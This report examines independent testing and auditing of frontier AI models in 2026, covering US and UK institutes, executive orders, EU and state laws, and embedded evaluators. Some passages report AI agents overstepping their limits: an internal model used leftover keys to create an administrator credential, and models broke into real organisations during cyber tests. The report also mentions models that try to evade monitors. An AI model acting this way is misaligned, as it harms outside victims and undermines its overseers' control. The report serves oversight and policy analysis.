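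For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for independent experts who had checked a company's evaluations of dangerous capabilities and how the company interpreted the results. It found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' leading models. Two other models are partial exceptions, since outsiders reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and METR asked OpenAI detailed questions about GPT-5. Anthropic's safety framework also provides for external reviews of its risk reports, but the institute found none that covered the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

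The July intrusion at OpenAI also involved a weakness in the company's security. Axios reports that on the same day agents broke into part of the company's cloud infrastructure, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind. The model used it to create a new administrator credential. A tester who sends questions to a model through an API cannot know that such a key has been left accessible.

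Testers also cannot see who makes the final decision about a release. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. Employees can see and report some of this, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

Companies could argue that outside tests already give them a reason to report their own results accurately. A developer would be embarrassed if it claimed that a model could barely hack and UK AISI then saw the model take over a simulated network. This check works best when both sides test the same ability and publish their results. It would not reveal a mistake in an area that only the company had tested, or a security weakness in the company's computer systems.

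### No duty to act on a result

None of the published memoranda requires a developer to delay or change a release because of test results. The unpublished American agreements could include such a requirement, but NIST says that they support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides how to respond.

The excerpts OpenAI has published from its private contracts with testers cover confidentiality and publication, and the company has not described any right for a tester to block a launch. Anthropic could legally have ignored Apollo Research's recommendation against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

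A developer might instead have promised in its own safety framework to stop if a model became too dangerous, whoever discovered the danger. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally, and some now consider what their competitors do. A developer may therefore respond to a tester's report of a serious problem by saying that a rival is about to release a model with the same problem.

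Developers may not have a firm duty to tell the government about serious risks. Google DeepMind told the institute that if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, it would "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities where this would help. The institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds.

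Governments can sometimes intervene without an agreement. In June 2026, within days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend the model. The department would have had this legal power even if Anthropic had never signed a memorandum. It is unclear from the institute's account whether a CAISI test led to the order.

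Testers make mistakes, which gives developers a serious objection to letting them veto a launch. CAISI, for example, at first dismissed the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent. A false alarm could delay a safe product for weeks. Companies might also offer less access if every alarming result could stop a launch. These are reasons to let developers challenge a finding before they have to act on it, but the published agreements do not require them to respond at all.

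## What happens when a government or a developer changes the terms?

Either side can change or end a voluntary arrangement, and in 2026 both did. The Trump administration removed CAISI's new director after four days, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic temporarily suspended outside cyber evaluations of its models. Most of the testing continued or resumed, but only because people on both sides still wanted it.

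### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without an act of Congress, so the next administration could change it without one. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. Tom's Hardware reports that he presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and setting standards.

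CAISI kept testing models for much the same dangers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish it in law, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. But its mission had shifted towards national security and competition with China. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to lead evaluations related to national security, and late that year it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones.

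Some officials gave testing a lower priority. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in January 2026 that CAISI should concentrate on standards. An institute that only wrote standards would have much less need for unreleased models.

Congress funds CAISI but has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. A commerce secretary could probably reassign CAISI's staff or close it without asking Congress. CAISI's memoranda with developers would then be of little use, because nobody would be left to run the tests.

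In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the post. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The head of NIST then also became acting director of CAISI.

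CAISI also became more secretive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress were asking about this by August. CAISI still published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance on AI incidents that CAISI issued with two security agencies in October. Neither document included information about an unreleased American model.

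### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that marks a company as an unsafe supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June, adds that the two sides disagreed about domestic surveillance. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

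Anthropic nevertheless renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, and a government spokesperson confirmed in May that the partnership was continuing. One part of the government was therefore treating the company as a danger while another was working with it to test its models. Both sides had reasons to continue, since officials wanted to know what Anthropic's Mythos model could do and Anthropic had little to gain from another quarrel with Washington.

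This is good evidence that a testing agreement can survive a serious dispute, but weaker evidence of goodwill, because RUSI argues that a company with such a designation has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

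The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. It would work as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
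2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from when the partners get access, which may be well before the public launch. Suppose a developer wants to give banks and power companies a model on 1 November, so that they can look for flaws in their own systems before the public launch on 1 December. The government's preview could begin on 2 October, two months before the launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government the model on 31 October would also meet the scheme's terms.

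The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under a memorandum. The order doesn't name CAISI. It only requires the three agencies to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST.

The government has a reason to classify the tests, because developers could train models on published questions and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly to rival companies. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error.

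The order says that nothing in its section on models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners.

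### The order to cut off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. On 12 June, RUSI reports, Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive barring it from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

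According to RUSI, the government justified the directive on national security grounds, and the two sides disagreed about a jailbreak that adversaries might be able to exploit. An outside test could have helped settle such a disagreement. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on its abilities, but that the evaluations seem to have had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

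Much of this account depends on unnamed sources and earlier press reports, and there is little public information about how the restriction ended. The government must have relaxed it by late July, because UK AISI was using Mythos 5 in its own tests by then.

Transformer also mentions that the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with CAISI again playing only a marginal role. So within weeks of an order ruling out any mandatory approval scheme, two leading developers had found that the government could still delay their products.

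### When the tester's government can also restrict the model

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the directive. So a developer that lets CAISI look for flaws is showing them to a department that can restrict its product, even if CAISI's staff only want to help fix them.

The power to restrict exports could make testing more effective, because it gives the government a way to respond if a company ignores a serious finding.

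But it also gives developers a reason to be less open. If a company's engineers find a troubling jailbreak three weeks before a launch, and CAISI can only advise them, they lose little by asking for its help. If they think asking might lead to an export ban, they may prefer to fix the flaw quietly and give CAISI the model later. RUSI reports that developers are already reluctant to give access to the European Union's AI Office because it is a regulator. There is no public evidence that any developer has offered CAISI less access since June, but outsiders would probably not hear about it.

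The Fable 5 case also suggests that a good technical test may not protect a company from a political decision. If Transformer's account is right, Anthropic had the disadvantages of being tested by a government with regulatory powers, but there was little sign that the government used the results.

UK AISI is a less risky tester for a developer because it has no direct regulatory powers and Britain cannot take an American company's model off the American market. In the autumn, however, the US government's decisions affected UK AISI too.

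### The dispute over British testing

In early September, UK AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

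Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access as soon as possible.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s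 new AI models*, the official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

A British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request and said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies.

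On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

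Press accounts often present these events as one settled story, but the evidence for each part differs.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's own announcement |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | A senior US official and another person, both unnamed, in Politico; an unnamed British official, in Bloomberg |
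| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference. LBC states it as fact, while Mint writes only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied |
| UK AISI went without Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Press reports; neither company had replied to Kelly by the time of publication |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Trump's representatives and both companies had not immediately commented |
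| UK AISI is testing some of the latest models | Narayan, on the record |

The case for a real reversal became stronger on 1 December, when UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model. There is no similar public evidence for Mythos 5.1.

If the reports are right, the dispute lasted only weeks. Narayan was confident that the tests would go ahead, but he did not treat the dispute as permanently settled. He said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

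### When a developer stops the tests

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July 2026, after Claude had broken into real organisations during tests, and later resumed them. The pause is easy to defend, because such break-ins do harm regardless of what the test measures, and a developer that has just found a fault in its own test setup has good reason to check those of external evaluators.

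But the company alone decided when the evaluations would stop and restart. An evaluator halfway through a study had no public right to finish it. A developer with worse motives could give the same reason to postpone an unwelcome result, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference.

The halt may not have covered every tester. UK AISI was still running Mythos 5 in a cyber test on 25 July, when the model began attacking real people and organisations. Either Anthropic had exempted the institute or the halt had not yet reached it. A complete and immediate halt would have prevented some of the trouble here.

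### CAISI moves closer to the White House

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. By then, the administration had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and it soon renamed CAISI to match.

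A week later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had reportedly made the request about British testing. If the plan went ahead, Cairncross would both oversee some of CAISI's leaders and influence which foreign testers could see a model.

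In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters expect CAISI to gain influence and perhaps money. The supporters' argument has some merit, since CAISI had little say over Fable 5 when it had weaker ties to the White House.

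iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the September accord promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies relied on evaluators they had hired.

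Congress could make CAISI's position more secure, and several of its members have tried:

- In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that a Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024.
- In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.
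- Later that month, the House science committee approved a narrower bill from Obernolte, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Transformer describes what seems to be the same bill and gives its funding as $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan.

None of these had become law by early December, as far as public reports show. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass their bill before the new members took office on 3 January 2027. The article put the funding at $100 million a year, so it is unclear whether they meant the June draft or the version the committee had approved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame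 and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting a separate AI bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

A law would make it harder for a later administration to close CAISI, and that stability might help the institute attract and keep better staff. But the law would not necessarily give CAISI more authority. Under the bills described here, developers could still decline to provide a model, and officials could still ignore CAISI's findings.

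### Should American agencies go first?

The White House had a reasonable argument for testing models before Britain did. American agencies can use a model that can break into networks to find which of their own systems need repair, and they would want to finish the repairs before more people could use the model. Every extra tester also adds to the risk of a leak or an accident. UK AISI's July test, in which agents reached real organisations, shows that this risk is real. The developers are American companies, and American officials would face much of the blame if one of these companies' models caused a disaster.

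These arguments support a head start better than they support keeping an ally out indefinitely. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and neither government reported any harm from it. Britain also has hospitals and power stations to protect. If the companies released their September models in Britain as usual, any customer there could use them while the government's testers waited for the versions without safeguards.

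The delay could also hurt the United States. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported others in private, so this is not a fair measure of its skill. Still, a second institute with different staff and methods can catch what the first misses, and American users benefit when a developer fixes a flaw that British testers found.

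Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told Associated Press that treating access mainly as a matter of national security favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. RUSI warns that other countries may turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, if Washington can cut off their access overnight. Restrictions meant to contain dangerous abilities could therefore lead more countries to use models that nobody can control.

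A short head start for American agencies, with a published end date, would meet most of the security concerns and still leave time for a British test. The reported request had no public end date. The executive order sets a limit of 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the government has not said publicly whether UK AISI is one of them.

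## What do laws, audits and other proposals add?

Most alternatives to voluntary early access still let the developer choose its evaluators, but some limit its control over other decisions. The European Commission can demand access to a model and restrict its sale, and Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. The biggest practical change so far has been voluntary. Since October 2026, staff from METR have worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. All these arrangements depend on people who can evaluate advanced models, few of whom work outside the developers.

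### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to follow them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can also show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign the code. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. It covers evaluation throughout a model's life, not only at launch.

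Appendix 3.4 of the chapter suggests 20 business days for most evaluations and mentions giving evaluators a version of the model with few safeguards, its chain of thought and some of its internal signals. It says evaluators should also have enough computing power, documentation and technical support. This is more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported giving any outside tester in 2026. But the code's standard is "adequate" access, and the developer is the first to judge what is adequate.

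Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. An online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, which depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks. This spares testers from repeating work after every small update. The exception is riskier when a new model gets the same scores but behaves differently, for example by trying to evade its monitors.

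The second exception covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, and it should treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. This exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the requirement when evaluators are scarce.

Signatories report their evaluations to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risks. They also promise not to go ahead with a model if its risks are unacceptable, though each company defines "unacceptable" for itself. None of the published memoranda includes such a promise.

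The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and order its recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So a public authority can choose the tester, and the developer cannot simply refuse. But these powers cover only models offered in the EU, so a developer could avoid them by keeping a model off the European market.

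### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing those risks. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

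A developer could therefore comply by writing that no outsider had tested its model. Even that would be useful, because readers currently have to guess what a company's silence means. But a developer that must describe the "extent" of outside involvement may still leave out the tester's name, the dates or the findings. The rule costs very little, creates no new security risk and needs no extra evaluators, because it doesn't require any testing.

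The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The penalties are for breaking the disclosure rules, and a company that honestly reports an alarming test result has not broken those rules.

States can also use older laws against AI companies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem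 that every major AI lab had identified. The court has not yet ruled. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would never have shown a voluntary tester, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois passed a stronger law, SB 315, in 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large developers, whichever is later.

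The developer picks the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

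The developer must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the law requires it to publish. In return, auditors follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), auditors assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine the developer's internal controls and management, identify material deviations from the law, and recommend improvements where appropriate.

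An auditor could carry out all these tasks without prompting the model. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires each developer to write a safety framework that covers, among other things, outside evaluations and the risks of internal use. If a company writes a weak framework and follows it, the auditor may have few deviations to report.

Lawyers and vendors describe the publication rule slightly differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a "high-level summary" posted on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the developer must also publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body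 to the unredacted report. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys an advanced model and for five years afterward, so investigators might be able to obtain it later.

| | Voluntary early access | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the tester? | Usually the developer | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Nobody has to | The developer, from qualified auditors without financial conflicts |
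| What must the developer hand over? | Whatever it has agreed to | Adequate access, time and information | Nothing to a tester | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit |
| What must it publish? | Usually nothing | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | The extent of third parties' involvement | A summary of the audit, and apparently a redacted report |
| What follows a bad result? | The developer decides | The developer should stop if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can restrict the model | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | Penalties for violating the act |

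The Illinois penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, and only the attorney general can enforce them. These are small sums for the largest developers. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years. A company might worry more about a published finding that it had broken its own safety rules than about the fine.

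### Auditing a company instead of testing a model

Suppose a company promises not to release any model that solves more than half of a set of biology problems until its safeguards pass a second review. An outside tester gives the model similar problems and measures a score of 40%. An auditor finds in the company's records that an earlier version scored 60%, the second review never took place, and a manager approved the release anyway. Both can be right, because the tester measured what the model could do and the auditor checked whether the company kept its promise.

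Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. AALs therefore differ from the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a tester receives. An auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high AAL does not mean that the company is safe.

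| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need expert prompting; models the company has not disclosed; any deliberate concealment |
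| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal signals, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews | Selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of every model, training data, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception; flaws that nobody in the industry knows about |
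| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Unknown, because nobody can yet carry out such an audit |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best that existing practice had achieved and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

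At AAL-2, an auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model on sale is the same one they examined. Those checks would solve two of the problems with early access, unverified internal results and late changes to the model. They also require staff time at the developer and months of work by people who understand both machine learning and company records. AAL-3 would cost far more and put the model's weights within reach of more people. It makes sense for a company whose models could do enormous damage, but would be excessive for a minor update to a weak model.

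SB 315 does not name any of these levels. An Illinois auditor who reads logs, repeats tests and interviews staff might reach AAL-2, while one who relies on the company's documents could stay close to AAL-1. AI auditing has so few established standards that both audits could meet the law's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

### Evaluators inside the companies

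On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises or systems and can watch a model develop over time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier. Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

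Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or a settled way to fund them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois might also object if it regards a joint business as a "financial interest".

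The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

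Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so an evaluator described as independent may still be one the company can prevent from publishing. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier.

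OpenAI took longer. On 22 September, it set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix any problems found before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

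The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
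| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Much like Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
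| Conversations with staff | METR asked for private interviews | With employees whom OpenAI selects | Not described |
| Publication | Without a veto, but with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about publishing what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it makes interviews much less useful for anything the company prefers not to put in writing.

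Pre-release testing most often misses models that a company uses only internally. Transluce's staff will examine at least one such model at OpenAI, but the public will not see those results. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will publish which of its requests for further access OpenAI declined. Even brief access on these terms can reveal a good deal, especially if OpenAI declines many requests.

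METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns through trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would cover its monitoring. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and it would be hard to call it an audit.

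He welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes the same criticism more sharply. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which supports both criticisms. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

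### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

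The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Each company chooses its own external auditor, who would examine whether the company's controls work. This is closer to the Illinois audit than to an early-access test, but Illinois has rules on conflicts of interest and can impose fines.

The clearest follow-up has come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both link their embedded evaluators to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying its pilots "support" its commitments. The pilots only partly match what the accord describes. METR plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring, which would check a control, whereas Goodfire's work mostly helps with research.

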